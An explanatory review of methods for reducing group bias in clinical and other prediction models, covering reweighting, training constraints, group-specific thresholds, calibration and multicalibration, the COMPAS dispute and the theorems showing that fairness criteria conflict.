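In an influential early study, reweighting appeared to work much better than removing race from the model. Park, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, used insurance records of 573,634 women on Medicaid to predict postpartum depression. Their basic model flagged Black women 0.31 times as often as White women and caught a share of recorded cases that was 19 percentage points lower among Black women. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.79 and cut the gap to 2 points, while removing race raised the ratio to 0.61 and cut the gap to 5 points.

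*Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) lists other successes, including a model of health-care costs in which reweighting halved an average of four fairness measures, from 0.12 to 0.06. But all these figures are comparisons between groups, so they don't show whether a gap narrowed because one group did better or because the other did worse.

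Ionescu and colleagues separated the two effects in simulations released in November 2026. They generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of several conditions, with labels that were correct by construction. Group B always had a base rate of 10%. Group A had a base rate of 7%, 10% or 13.5% and made up a fifth or half of the population. They trained models with and without the weights and compared them on people held out of training.

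Reweighting did the most harm when the group with the higher base rate was small. That group's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. When the group with the higher base rate was the majority, its false negative rate rose by only 2 points. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed these increases.

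Small groups change more because the weights pull every group's base rate towards the overall rate, which is closer to that of the larger group. If a fifth of people belong to a group with a base rate of 13.5% and the rest to a group with a rate of 10%, the overall rate is 10.7%. The small group's rate then falls by 2.8 points, while the large group's rises by 0.7.

In a population of 10,000, this means about 16 more missed cases in the small group and about 17 fewer in the large one, so the total hardly changed. Someone who wants equal false negative rates could still call reweighting a success, because the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. But the small group started with the lower rate (the large group's was about 41%), and about three quarters of the improvement came from missing more people in the small group. Reweighting would therefore not let a hospital find more cases in one group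 without missing more in the other.

The pattern can also favour the smaller group. When that group had the lower base rate, its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2 points.

The effect appeared in all six types of model the researchers tested, with increases of 3.9 to 6.2 points for the small group with the higher base rate. One type, a decision tree, had almost no gap in that condition until reweighting created one of 4.3 points. The simulations used a single threshold of 50% and gave every model the person's group as an input. The harm could be smaller in a tool that leaves race out, though Ionescu and colleagues did not test that.

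### When cases are missing from the records

All of this assumes that the labels are right. If doctors miss more cases in one group, raising that group's recorded base rate towards the average may make the scores more accurate.

Postpartum depression seems to be such a case. In *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026) linked survey answers from 1,216 new mothers on Medicaid in Michigan to their insurance claims. All the women had reported symptoms, but only 27.2% of the Black women had a recorded diagnosis of a mood or anxiety disorder, compared with 44.5% of the White women. The difference did not shrink between 2016 and 2020. An earlier survey in several parts of the US found no racial difference, but it asked women whether they had received a diagnosis, and some may have answered based on their own view of their symptoms.

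Suppose that 200 of 1,000 Black women and 200 of 1,000 White women are depressed, and that doctors record cases at the Michigan rates. The records then contain 54 and 89 cases, or base rates of 5.4% and 8.9%. Reweighting makes both rates about 7%, which is far below the true 20% but removes a false difference between the groups. If Black women's true rate were higher than White women's, reweighting would only partly repair the data, because equal rates would still underestimate Black women's risk.

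Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, used records from a Los Angeles hospital that screens patients for depression after they give birth. They used the screening questionnaire result as the label, so a case could count even if no doctor had diagnosed it. Among 19,430 patients, those from racial and ethnic minorities were more likely to screen positive than non-Hispanic White patients, the opposite of the pattern in the Medicaid records. Several of the researchers later worked on the November 2026 simulations.

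Without weights, the Los Angeles models flagged minority patients an average of 24 percentage points more often than White patients and missed them 18 points less often. Reweighting cut the first difference to 2 points and reversed the second, so the models missed minority patients slightly more often. The weights had given extra influence to White patients who screened positive, because that combination was now rarer. Wong and colleagues warn that reweighting may bring back the bias they had avoided by changing the label.

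The same formula, applied to the same illness, raised Black women's scores when the label was a diagnosis and lowered minority patients' scores when the label was a questionnaire. The questionnaire is probably more accurate, but it isn't perfect either. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that low-income Black women report milder symptoms than other women with the same diagnosis. A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the records, such as a survey or universal screening, before deciding whether a difference in base rates is real.

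Liu and colleagues suspected that their hospital's records showed who got treatment rather than who was ill, so they set the weights in two of their three reweighted models using a rate from the literature, 1 in 7, instead of the recorded rate. On the hospital's 2019 data, the reweighted models caught between 66% and 72% of recorded cases. A model that the team had simply retrained without race caught 94%, and its ratio of flag rates between non-White and White patients was about the same as theirs, at 0.49. The team chose that model because they considered a missed case worse than an unneeded offer of education or social support.

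This is weaker evidence against reweighting than it looks. The Kamiran and Calders weights leave the overall base rate unchanged, so they don't obviously explain why the models missed so many more people overall. The reweighted models also ranked patients about as well as before, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97. Their scores seem to have dropped relative to the fixed 30% threshold, in which case a lower threshold might have identified many of the missed cases.

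### Other weights and extra records

In their audit, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An used a model to predict 30-day readmission in Diabetes 130-US Hospitals, a public dataset of 101,766 hospital stays. They based the weights only on a patient's racial group, which left each group's base rate of readmission unchanged. The model did not use race to make predictions, but its inputs showed which entries were missing.

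| Measure | Before | After | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.648 | 0.640 | Worse |
| Brier score (average squared error of the scores) | 0.231 | 0.213 | Better |
| Largest gap in flag rates between racial groups | 20.6 points | 12.4 points | Better |
| Lowest share of readmissions caught in any racial group, divided by the highest | 0.44 | 0.29 | Worse |

The last result is very uncertain because some groups had few readmissions. The improvement in flag rates did not appear in a second dataset of synthetic Medicare claims, where the largest gap grew from 69 to 73 points. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers claimed that the method improved both fairness and the ranking of patients, but they withdrew that claim when they rebuilt the analysis from the raw data. They added the weights and the information about missing entries at the same time, so nobody can tell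 which caused the changes.

Another approach is to search for weights that do well on a chosen measure. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, trains a model with each set, and then combines and alters the most successful sets over many rounds. Each set has one weight for every combination of group and label. Considering only sex requires four weights, but considering sex, race and age with two categories each requires 16, and some of those combinations may contain very few people.

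Across eleven public datasets, two of them medical, the evolved weights could balance fairness and accuracy better than either the standard formula or no weights. They helped on the most datasets when the goal was demographic parity and on fewer when the goal was similar false negative rates, so searching for weights does not fully overcome the formula's limits. The researchers also chose the best evolved models by their results on the test data, which may overstate how well the method works because it tries many sets of weights.

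Developers can also add records by oversampling, which means copying records from a smaller group until the groups are the same size. *Predictive Models for Low Birth Weight* (2025) compared this with five other changes to a model, using 191,943 births in Arkansas. The original model correctly predicted 82% of low-weight births among Black mothers. Oversampling was the only one of the six changes that did not significantly reduce that share, perhaps because copying a whole group does not change the proportion of low-weight births in it. But it did not significantly improve AUC for any group, which is unsurprising because copies contain no new information.

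Synthetic records might add some variety to the data. Huang and colleagues describe a diagnostic model for diabetic eye disease whose accuracy differed by 12.5 percentage points between groups. Adding artificial images designed to look like real retinas reduced the gap to 7.5 points, and adding images designed to show the right disease status reduced it to 0.5. Gulamali and colleagues caution that generated data can't necessarily replace good real records, because large models can deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on the output of other models.

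## The view that error rates should be equal: training constraints and group thresholds

Reweighting does not use information about a model's mistakes, so a developer who wants equal error rates has to aim for them directly. The argument for equal error rates is that people in the same situation should face the same risk of a mistake, whichever group they belong to. When the tool in the invented example selects benefit claims for fraud investigation, an honest claimant in group A is almost four times as likely to be investigated as an honest claimant in group B, only because fraud is more common among other people in group A.

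Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) first set out this view in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, where they defined both equalized odds and equal opportunity. They first criticize demographic parity, which a lender could meet by choosing carefully among applicants in one group and approving people in the other at random, as long as it approved the same share of each. Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds allows a perfect predictor even where base rates differ, and a more accurate model can meet it more easily.

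Their other argument is about who bears the loss when predictions are poor. A lender may not think it worthwhile to learn to predict repayment in a small group. With a single threshold, this harms members of that group who would have repaid but can't get a loan. If the lender has to approve the same share of people who would repay in every group, it must also approve more people in the poorly predicted group who won't repay. The lender then loses money and can reduce the loss by collecting better data.

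Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a lender profits from lending to anyone with at most an 18% chance of defaulting. The most profitable policy ignored fairness and set a separate threshold for each racial group. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of that profit, but Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity, which gives applicants who would repay the same chance of a loan in every group, earned 92.8%. Equalized odds earned 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

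Equalized odds reduced the lender's profit more than equal opportunity did because the scores were most accurate for white people. To match both error rates across groups, the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group that is hardest to predict. The profit figures are only an illustration, because the researchers used a broad definition of default to make the difference between the two standards easier to see.

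The argument about incentives applies better to a lender than to a hospital. A lender loses money on its own bad loans, but if a clinic with a fixed number of nurses calls more patients in one group, it has to call fewer in another, so the harm falls on patients. A clinic that bought its model from a vendor also can't do much to improve the predictions.

Equal error rates also don't prove that a tool is fair, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge. They imagine two scores for predicting repayment. One relies partly on the language an applicant speaks at home, which is related to repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. The other relies on income, which directly affects repayment and is lower in one group. Many people would object only to the first score, yet both fail equalized odds. In the example, score, group and outcome are related in exactly the same way for both scores,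 so no test based only on those three facts could tell the scores apart. The researchers recommend treating a gap in error rates as a reason to investigate further, and they stress that the labels have to be reliable.

### Penalties and constraints during training

A developer can reduce a gap by making it costly during training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors, and the developer can add a penalty for the difference between groups:

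total cost = error rate + λ × gap in error rates

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model is wrong about 20% of people and has a gap of 10 percentage points, while another is wrong about 21% and has a gap of 4 points. Training favours the model with the lower total of error rate plus λ times the gap. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.210 and 0.214, so training favours the first model. If λ is 0.5, they are 0.25 and 0.23, so it favours the second. The choice of λ is a value judgement about how many extra mistakes are worth accepting for a smaller gap.

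With a constraint, the developer instead chooses the largest acceptable gap, say 2 points, and the training method works out how heavy the penalties need to be. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, introduced a widely used method of this kind, exponentiated gradient reduction. It trains the same type of model many times with different weights on the records. If the goal is equal false positive rates in the invented example, the steps are as follows:

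1. Train an ordinary model and compare each group's false positive rate with the overall rate. The overall rate is 10% (160 of 1,600 people without the outcome), so A, at 17.1%, is 7.1 points above it and B, at 4.4%, is 5.6 points below.
2. Raise the price of a false positive in A and lower it in B. The prices depend exponentially on the sum of the gaps so far, up to a fixed limit, so a gap that persists soon becomes expensive.
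3. Turn the prices into weights and train a new model. Records on which a mistake now costs more get more weight. If the price of a false positive in B falls far enough, training can even treat some honest people in B as people the model should flag.
4. Repeat until neither a different model nor different prices would change the total cost by more than a small preset amount.

The finished tool keeps the models from all the rounds and picks one at random for each person, so the same person could get a different answer on a second try. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, on the training data, the tool's error is close to the lowest possible within the chosen limit on the gap.

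The method works with any type of model that can learn from weighted records. The developer needs data on people's groups during training, but the finished tool can run without it. The method can't enforce calibration or equal precision, because those standards apply to the people who get a certain score or a flag, and that set of people changes with each new model.

Adversarial training replaces the explicit limit with a second model. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train one model to predict the outcome and another, the adversary, to guess a person's group from that prediction. They adjust the first model to make its predictions more accurate and the adversary's guesses worse. If the adversary also has the true outcome, the prediction helps it only when predictions differ between groups for people with the same outcome, which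 violates equalized odds. On census data about income, the method came very close to equalized odds with little loss of accuracy. It suits models such as neural networks, which learn through many small adjustments.

### A threshold for each group

An institution can also keep the model unchanged and set a separate score threshold for flagging people in each group. This method, called threshold adjustment, uses the scores, groups and outcomes of past cases to find the thresholds at which the groups' error rates match.

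In the invented example, the single threshold already equalizes the false negative rates, but a fraud office would probably care more about the false positive rates. To raise B's false positive rate to A's 17.1%, the office has to flag about 154 of the 900 honest people in B. It already flags 40, and the other 114 have to come from the 160 honest people who score 20%, which is about 71% of them. Because the office can't tell who is honest, it has to choose 71% of everyone in that band by lottery, or about 143 of 200 people.

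The lottery also flags about 29 of the 40 people in the band who have the outcome, so B's false negative rate falls to 11.4%. B's precision falls to about 36%, because most of the new flags are wrong. The office could instead lower A's false positive rate to B's level by flagging only about 26% of A's top band. To equalize flag rates, it would have to flag everyone in B's middle band.

| Rule | People flagged (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | False negative rate (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
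|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 300, 100 | 17.1%, 4.4% | 40%, 40% | 60%, 60% |
| Equal false positive rates, by flagging more people in B | 300, 243 | 17.1%, 17.1% | 40%, 11.4% | 60%, 36% |
| Equal false positive rates, by flagging fewer people in A | 78, 100 | 4.4%, 4.4% | 84.4%, 40% | 60%, 60% |
| Equal flag rates | 300, 300 | 17.1%, 22.2% | 40%, 0% | 60%, 33% |
| Both error rates equal | 300, 214 | 17.1%, 17.1% | 40%, 40% | 60%, 28% |

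The two ways of equalizing false positive rates have very different results. Flagging more people in B uncovers about 29 more frauds, but 114 more honest people there face an investigation, and nobody in A is better off. Flagging fewer people in A spares 89 honest people an investigation but lets 133 more frauds through. Someone who cares only about equal false positive rates has no reason to prefer one to the other.

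To meet equalized odds, as in the last row, the office flags 91% of B's top band and 14% of everyone else in B, again by lottery. It finds the same 60 frauds in B as it did with a single threshold but investigates 114 more honest people, which is levelling down. The score separates fraudulent from honest claims better in B than in A, and the office has to give up that advantage to equalize the error rates.

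The method that Hardt and colleagues propose regularly uses lotteries. One threshold per group is enough to equalize one error rate across groups, at least when scores take many different values, but it rarely equalizes two. To equalize both, they set two thresholds in a group. The institution flags everyone above the higher threshold and a random share of the people between the two. Two people in the same group with the same score can then get different decisions, which an official might find hard to explain to the one who loses.

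Reject option classification changes only the decisions nearest the threshold, where the model is least certain. Suppose a hospital offers extra care to patients who score above 50%, and the tool misses more patients in one group. Among patients who score between 45% and 55%, the hospital could offer care to everyone in that group and no one in the other. This has the same effect as setting the threshold at 45% for the first group and 55% for the second. In *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025) used software to search for the range of scores that best narrowed the gap in false negative rates.

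### When a hospital buys a finished model

A hospital that buys a model can often change only how it uses the model's scores. As Dang and colleagues explain, repairing the data requires access to the original training records, which may be private, and adding a constraint means retraining the model. Retraining is expensive and difficult for a hospital even if the vendor permits it. Choosing thresholds for each group requires only scores, groups and outcomes from past patients. To apply them, however, the hospital has to know each new patient's group, and the law may limit how it uses race or sex.

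Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, tested this approach in the NYC Health + Hospitals system. They examined two models in its electronic patient records, one predicting urgent asthma visits and the other unplanned readmissions. They compared false negative rates by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The largest gaps were by race and ethnicity in the asthma model and by insurance in the readmission model, so they tried to narrow those gaps.

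They counted a remedy as successful if it left every gap below 5 percentage points, reduced accuracy by less than 10% and changed the number of alerts by less than 20%. Threshold adjustment met all three limits, but reject option classification did not. The limits still allow considerable drawbacks. For example, a remedy could pass while adding almost 200 alerts a month at a hospital that already has 1,000. But limiting the change in alerts is sensible, because a fairer list is of little use if staff can't get through it.

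A 5-point limit is hard to check in a small group. If a hospital has records of 50 readmissions in a group and the tool missed 20 of them, the false negative rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The hospital would need about 370 readmissions to reduce that margin to 5 points.

Reject option classification did much better when Dang and colleagues compared seven methods that adjust a finished model's output. They tested the methods on eight datasets, four of them medical, and three types of model. On average, reject option classification and a form of threshold adjustment from an earlier paper by Dang offered the best balance, narrowing gaps in error rates with little loss of accuracy. Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds method also narrowed the gaps considerably but lost more accuracy. Two of the seven methods did not narrow the gaps.

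The results from New York don't necessarily contradict this. Dang and colleagues did not measure changes in the number of alerts, so a method could do well in their comparison and still exceed New York's limit. They also averaged their results over many datasets, but a hospital needs to know what will happen with its own patients.

In their comparison, narrowing the gap for one characteristic, such as sex, also sometimes widened the gap for another, such as race. In 36% of cases, reject option classification widened the combined gap in error rates for a characteristic it was not adjusting. Threshold adjustment did so in 18%. Suppose a hospital lowers the threshold for women from 50% to 40%. If white women are more likely than other women to score between 40% and 50%, the change helps white patients most and can widen a racial gap. A hospital that adjusts a readmission model by insurance,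 as in New York, therefore has to recheck the gaps by race, sex and language.

### Smaller gaps in opioid treatment, at a cost

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, compared remedies from all three stages on the same data. They used records of 366,825 courses of outpatient medication for opioid addiction in the US and trained four types of model to predict which patients would drop out early.

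Every type of model gave false alarms to Black patients far more often than to white patients. The models also identified a larger share of the Black patients who dropped out than of the white patients who did, by 22 to 25 percentage points. Actual dropout differed much less. By the study's counts, about 60% of courses of treatment for Black patients ended early, compared with 53% for white patients. The models had AUCs of only 0.66 to 0.69, so many scores were probably close to the threshold, and a small difference between groups can then move many people across it. Leaving out race and the other personal characteristics hardly changed the models' overall performance, and the gaps remained.

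All three remedies narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white patients, shown here in percentage points:

| Type of model | No remedy | Reweighting | Exponentiated gradient reduction | Threshold adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | Not tested | 19.9 |

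Threshold adjustment worked best on every model except the neural network. The researchers suggest that most of the neural network's scores were close to 0 or 1, so a small change in threshold would affect few people. They did not use exponentiated gradient reduction on the neural network because they considered its training too unstable with changing weights. Reweighting did surprisingly well for a method that ignores error rates, perhaps because the two groups' base rates were fairly close.

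Narrowing the gaps between groups often increased errors in at least one of them. Threshold adjustment reduced false alarms for Black patients and increased them for white patients. In some cases, false alarms rose in both groups even though the gap between them shrank.

It is also unclear which group the original models treated worse. If a clinic offers flagged patients counselling or help with transport, white patients who are about to drop out lose more, because the models miss them more often. If the clinic requires flagged patients to take more of their doses under supervision, the false alarms mainly burden Black patients. Wang and colleagues mention both kinds of response, but their data don't show what clinics would do with a flag, so the study can't determine which error rate a clinic should equalize first.

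### Gaps that remained among college students

Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, had less success with models that predicted whether students who went to a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree. The models used 27 facts, such as grades, family income and type of school. The data came from a US survey of about 15,200 students who were in tenth grade in 2002.

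The study counts graduation as the positive outcome, so a false negative is a student whom the model expected to fail but who graduated. The random forest model made both kinds of error at very different rates:

| Group | Graduates whom the model expected to fail | Non-graduates whom the model expected to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
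| Asian | 6% | 73% |

A college that used these predictions for admissions would be more likely to turn away Black and Hispanic students who could have graduated. A college that used them to decide whom to support would be more likely to overlook white and Asian students who were going to fail. Gándara and colleagues point out that the same bias could direct more help to Black and Hispanic students, though they worry that staff might expect less of those students.

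The researchers tried four remedies. Reweighting made little difference. A second method altered inputs such as a student's native language so that they revealed less about race, which helped Black students in particular. The other two methods added fairness constraints during training. One of these, exponentiated gradient reduction, narrowed the gaps most of the four. The other narrowed the gaps in error rates but not in how often the model predicted success, and its results varied more depending on which students were used for training.

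None of the four methods eliminated the gaps. Eliminating them is a stricter test than New York's, which allowed differences of up to 5 points. Most of the methods reduced accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points. The fourth raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is surprising because a constraint normally makes a model somewhat less accurate.

Part of the trouble may be that the remedies required the researchers to divide students into two groups, with white and Asian students in one and Black, Hispanic and mixed-race students in the other. A method can bring the averages of the two groups closer together without doing the same for each racial or ethnic group within them, and exponentiated gradient reduction did work better for Hispanic students than for Black students. But this can't be the whole explanation, because gaps also remained between the two combined groups.

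Another likely reason is that a constraint applies to the training records and holds only approximately for new people. Error rates vary more from sample to sample for smaller groups. Across 30 random splits of the data into training and test records, the results varied much more for Black and Hispanic students than for white students.

Gándara and colleagues did not test threshold adjustment. They argued that methods applied after training often give worse results, and that colleges are less likely to accept a method that changes a student's prediction after the model has made it. The opioid study gives some reason to doubt the claim about worse results, since threshold adjustment narrowed the racial gap the most in three of its four types of model. The concern about acceptance is harder to dismiss, especially if matching the error rates requires a lottery.

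## The view that a score should mean the same for everyone, and why this conflicts with equal error rates

To equalize false alarms in the invented example, the fraud office had to investigate people in group B with a 20% chance of fraud but not people in group A with the same chance. Many researchers consider that unfair in itself. They think flagging anyone should require equally strong evidence, so an institution should make its scores as accurate as it can and then apply the same threshold to everyone.

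### One threshold, set by costs and benefits

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the threshold from the costs and benefits of acting. Suppose an investigation costs £200, including staff time and the claimant's trouble, and stopping a fraud saves £500. If the chance of fraud is r, the average gain from investigating is 500r − 200, which is positive when r is above 40%. The office gains an average of £100 by investigating each person in the 60% band and loses an average of £100 on each person in the 20% band, whichever group they belong to. If it set a different threshold for one group, it would either investigate some people at an expected loss or miss investigations with an expected gain.

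With a single threshold, error rates usually differ between groups because they depend on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, but on this view fairness depends on how the institution treats people right at the threshold.

Corbett-Davies and Goel use bail to illustrate the problem. Suppose police start arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences, and judges release them all before trial because they are unlikely to commit violence. The number of harmless Black defendants in jail stays the same, but the false positive rate falls because they are now a smaller share of all harmless Black defendants. Yet the new policy has arguably hurt Black people.

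They also dispute the argument that equal error rates would push institutions to collect better data on groups they predict poorly, because an institution could equalize the rates by making its predictions worse. In Broward County, Florida, their model of violent reoffending ranked Black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than white ones (AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75), yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then blurred the Black defendants' scores by giving high-risk and low-risk people the same average score. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

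### Recalibration and multicalibration

A single threshold treats people alike only if the score is calibrated. Broward County's courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A judge who detained everyone scoring 7 or more would hold women to a stricter standard than men.

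Recalibration by group corrects this. The developer takes records that the model has not seen, works out how often people in each group with a given score had the outcome, and replaces their score with that rate. If women with a score of 40% have the outcome 30% of the time, their score becomes 30%. Recalibration would also undo the distortion from reweighting in the invented example, where people in A with a 60% risk got a score of 47%. Recalibration usually keeps people in a group in the same order, so it can't help where the model ranks them badly.

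Calibration is also hard to measure in small groups. Auditors often use the average distance between scores and observed rates, ignoring direction, so chance errors don't cancel out. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) gives an example in which a true error of 1 percentage point is measured as 2.5 points on average. The exaggeration is larger in smaller samples, so scores can look worse calibrated for a minority group than for the majority when they aren't. The paper proposes corrections that remove much of this exaggeration.

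Checking one group at a time can also miss errors, because people belong to several groups at once. Suppose a tool gives a 20% risk score to each of 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men. The outcome happens to 30 of the Black women and 30 of the white men, but to only 10 of the Black men and 10 of the white women. The rate is 20% among women, men, Black people and white people, so the tool passes a check by sex and another by race. But it underestimates the risk for Black women and white men.

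*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. One way to achieve this is to search for a group in which the people given a particular score have an observed rate too far from that score, shift their scores, and repeat until the search finds no more. A single round isn't enough, because a correction for women also changes the scores of Black women and can make scores less calibrated among Black people. The paper proves that multicalibration is achievable for any collection of sufficiently large groups, with a model only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

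Companies have made little use of multicalibration so far. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, attributes this to methods that need developers to list the groups in advance, don't scale to large datasets, or make the model worse in other ways, and it presents a method designed to avoid these problems. In health care, the adjustment often relies on a small set of held-out records, so *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) builds the requirement into training instead. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that auditing a finished model by estimating its multicalibration error can take more computation than training a multicalibrated model.

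A score can be calibrated without being useful, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) stresses. Suppose a tool gave everyone in group A a score of 30% and everyone in group B a score of 10%, and those were the groups' actual rates. The scores would be calibrated for both groups but would show no differences between members of the same group. Multicalibration over many varied groups rules out such scores, because any of those groups with different rates must have different average scores. It doesn't make error rates equal, however.

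### The COMPAS dispute and the arithmetic behind it

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates became widely known in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been classed as high-risk, and ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that among defendants with a score of 7, 61% of Black people and 60% of white people were later rearrested.

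Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both could be right. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

1. The number with the outcome is N × p, and the tool catches N × p × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate.
2. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. With a precision of 60%, that is 0.4 / 0.6, or two wrong flags for every three correct ones.
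3. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR).

N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

In the invented example, precision is 60% and the false negative rate is 40% in both groups, so only the first term differs:

- Group A: 0.3 / 0.7 × 0.4 / 0.6 × 0.6 = 17.1%
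- Group B: 0.1 / 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.6 × 0.6 = 4.4%

In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

An institution can choose which of the three measures to leave unequal. The original tool has unequal false positive rates. The office could equalize both those rates and precision by flagging far fewer people in A, but the false negative rate there would rise from 40% to 84%. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculates that the same choice would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by setting a different threshold for each group.

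### What the theorems rule out

Chouldechova's identity applies to flags at a particular threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, so moving the threshold is no escape. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
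- People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, and suppose x and y are the same in both groups. In the invented example:

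- Group A: 700x + 300y = 300
- Group B: 900x + 100y = 100

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. The invented tool gives people with the outcome an average score of 44% in both groups, but people without it average 24% in A and 6% in B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a tool comes close to meeting all three conditions, either its predictions must be close to perfect or the groups' base rates must be close to equal. This holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a human expert who estimates risks would not avoid the conflict.

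The theorems rule out meeting every condition at once, but the gaps can be small when base rates are similar. An institution can still have equal error rates if it accepts unequal precision. A poorly calibrated model with wide gaps in error rates can also become better calibrated and more accurate and narrow those gaps at the same time, as long as it doesn't have to reach perfect equality on every measure.

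### Levelling down

Equalising error rates can make one group worse off without helping the other, which is called levelling down. In the invented example, giving B the same false positive rate (17.1%) and false negative rate (40%) as A raises B's false alarms from 40 to about 154 without finding any more cases or benefiting anyone in A.

Levelling up would mean cutting A's false alarms from 120 to about 31 while still finding the same 180 cases. A new threshold can't do that, because everyone in A's top band has the same score. The institution would need new information that distinguishes the real cases from the false alarms. Precision would then be about 85% in A and 60% in B, so the three measures would still not all be equal, but about 89 fewer people in A would face a false alarm.

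Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose measuring how much good a tool does in each group instead of comparing error rates. They use this formula:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + (λ / N) × (TP − t / (1 − t) × FP)

TP and FP are the numbers of correct flags and false alarms, and t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If t is 40%, then among ten people at exactly that risk, the benefit of four useful treatments equals the harm of six unnecessary ones. Each false alarm therefore offsets 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, of a correct flag. The number λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents.

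The term 1 − p is the share of people who would not have had the outcome even without treatment. The standard formula for net benefit leaves this term out, so a policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, even though it does more harm in a group with more illness. With the term included, a score of 1 means the outcome does no harm in the group, and a score of 0 means everyone has the outcome and nobody gets treatment.

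Suppose the invented tool offers patients a treatment that prevents 60% of cases and is worthwhile above a 40% risk. The subgroup net benefits, per 1,000 people, are:

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 700 | 900 | 200 |
| One threshold for everyone | 760 | 920 | 160 |
| Both error rates equal | 760 | 874 | 114 |

The single threshold helps both groups, but it helps A more because A has more illness to prevent. Equalizing the error rates narrows the gap further, but only by leaving B worse off than it would be without the tool. A smaller gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy is better.

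Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with a model that would refer people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme. Per 10,000 people, the model raised the net benefit by 55 for Asian participants and 7 for white participants. It helped every ethnic group and narrowed the gap between these two by 48. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but made both groups worse off. These results were calculated rather than observed, on the assumption that the programme works equally well for everyone.

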